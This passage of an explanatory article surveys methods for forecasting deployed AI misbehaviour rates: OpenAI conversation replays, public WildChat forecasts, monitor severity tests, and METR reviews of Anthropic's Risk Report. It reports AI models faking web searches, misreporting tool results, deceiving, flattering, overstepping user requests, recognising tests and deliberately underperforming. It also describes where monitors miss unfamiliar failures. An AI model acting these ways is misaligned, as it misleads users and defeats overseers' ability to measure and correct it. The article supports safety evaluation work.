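The simulation did better where rates changed more. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in only three. But this split favours the simulation, because the first group includes only cases where the old rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer doesn't know before release which cases those will be. The simulation did sometimes predict an increase, which a forecast of no change can never do.

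### The 21-fold miss

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replayed conversations should contain about 70 cases at the actual rate, compared with three or four at the forecast rate.

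The forecast may have missed because users asked for different things or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. If GPT-5.4 produces the wrong rate on its own conversations, the error must come from the environment, because those are the right conversations. If the two replays give different rates, that difference comes from the conversations.

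Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this, so later forecasts may be more accurate, but this has not yet been tested in the same way.

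A developer who only compared test prompts with real ones would have missed the problem, because it was mostly in the environment and not in what users wrote.

What users ask affects the rates to some extent. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from the previous model's whole period of use, but now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

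### Failures too rare to count

A replay can only count failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen about 5,000 times in a billion answers, yet a replay of 200,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing none. Assistant B, which recommended a fatal dose once in 10 million requests, would pass a replay of a million conversations about 90% of the time.

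New kinds of failure are harder to find because nobody has yet written instructions for grading them. Williams and colleagues had an automated auditor look for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, and it would have discovered calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

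For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new behaviours in about 700,000 real conversations. If it detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and if there are at most ten such behaviours, this result rules out any with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A new failure just below that limit could still occur 28,000 times in a billion answers.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, as in importance sampling. This could make rare failures measurable if old conversations can trigger them, but replaying more old conversations may never produce a failure that depends on something only the new model can do.

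### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only the developer has recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public set of conversations with much older models from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 misbehaviours with those in real use.

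The old conversations were poor substitutes in several ways. About two-thirds contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less.

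In these figures, a gap of two or three years worsened the match between P and Q and made the forecasts less accurate, but the drop in accuracy was far smaller than a worst-case bound would have to allow.

Six of the misbehaviours, such as misreporting what a tool returned, are connected with longer tasks and software tools. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, and the average error factor for these six was about 37 times as large as for the others. Since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for much of that average.

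Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error factor for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

Anyone can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to look for high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

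Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may determine much of a model's Petri score. If so, Petri and the evaluation on ordinary conversations both measure general quality, and we can infer little about rare and severe failures from their agreement. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

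### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may call tools that the old one never used. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They used the tool simulator that had been hard to distinguish from real tools.

OpenAI first checked the method by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own tasks with simulated tools. The model's rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, and OpenAI reports that they were just about within the margins of error. This shows that the simulated tools did not distort the rates much for a model already in use, but it does not test a forecast for a new model. The record of what the tools returned the first time is one of the simulator's most useful resources, and it helps less when a new model takes a different path, which is also where new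 failures are most likely.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5. The system card reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, meaning it more often acted against what users wanted, for instance by changing code when they only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4.

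These counts depend on a monitor that reads each interaction and assigns the level. In a test on known problems, OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real interactions that people had rated as level 3, and it assigned at least that level 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then imitated an unfamiliar problem by removing the problem's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of level 3 interactions at least a 2, but fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed many failures of a new kind. OpenAI said it was developing further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

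### What a record of forecasts supports

Replay draws test inputs from real use, which shrinks the difference between evaluation and deployment but does not bound it. The TV bound still applies to the remaining difference, but no feasible sample could show that this difference is small enough to make the bound useful. The case for believing a new forecast is that earlier forecasts were mostly close and that the next release will resemble the earlier ones.

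So far, the record covers only three releases from one company, and the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcomes for only one of them. The 20 forecasts are not independent, because they used the same conversations and software, so a single fault can affect several at once. One of the 20 was wrong by more than a factor of five. If the next model's forecasts are equally reliable, the developer should expect about one of them to be that wrong, without knowing which. OpenAI called the method experimental in the GPT-5.5 system card and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

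The record also can't show failures that the grader doesn't recognise. The grader will count none of them in the replay or after release, so the forecast will look perfect.

A new model may attract new users and new uses. People who find that it can manage their accounts will ask it to, but conversations with its predecessor contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken to cover a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Attackers also adapt, and a trick that works only on the new model won't appear in conversations with the old one.

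The new model also influences what users say next. If it tended to flatter users, they might trust it more with every turn and eventually ask for advice they would not otherwise have sought. A replay would not show this, because the new model writes only one answer, following earlier answers by its predecessor. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their comparison of the two sets of conversations is also reassuring, since GPT-5.4's own conversations already contained its influence on users, and switching to them changed no rate by more than about 2.5 times. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models, and a bigger change in style or ability could have a larger effect.

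### Judging catastrophic risk

A developer can't build up a track record of forecasting catastrophes, because even one catastrophe would be too many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore relies on a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment which shows up in most situations would very likely have been noticed. The last claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it too assumes that new models resemble old ones. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

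METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, largely agreed with the conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

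The review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of the trouble with distribution shift. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic attack won't carry one out in deployment, however differently it behaves there. The argument lowers M and doesn't require an estimate of how often failures occur. But it requires tests that bring out everything the model can do, and it could fail if the model deliberately performed badly on them.

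It also has to be repeated for each more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
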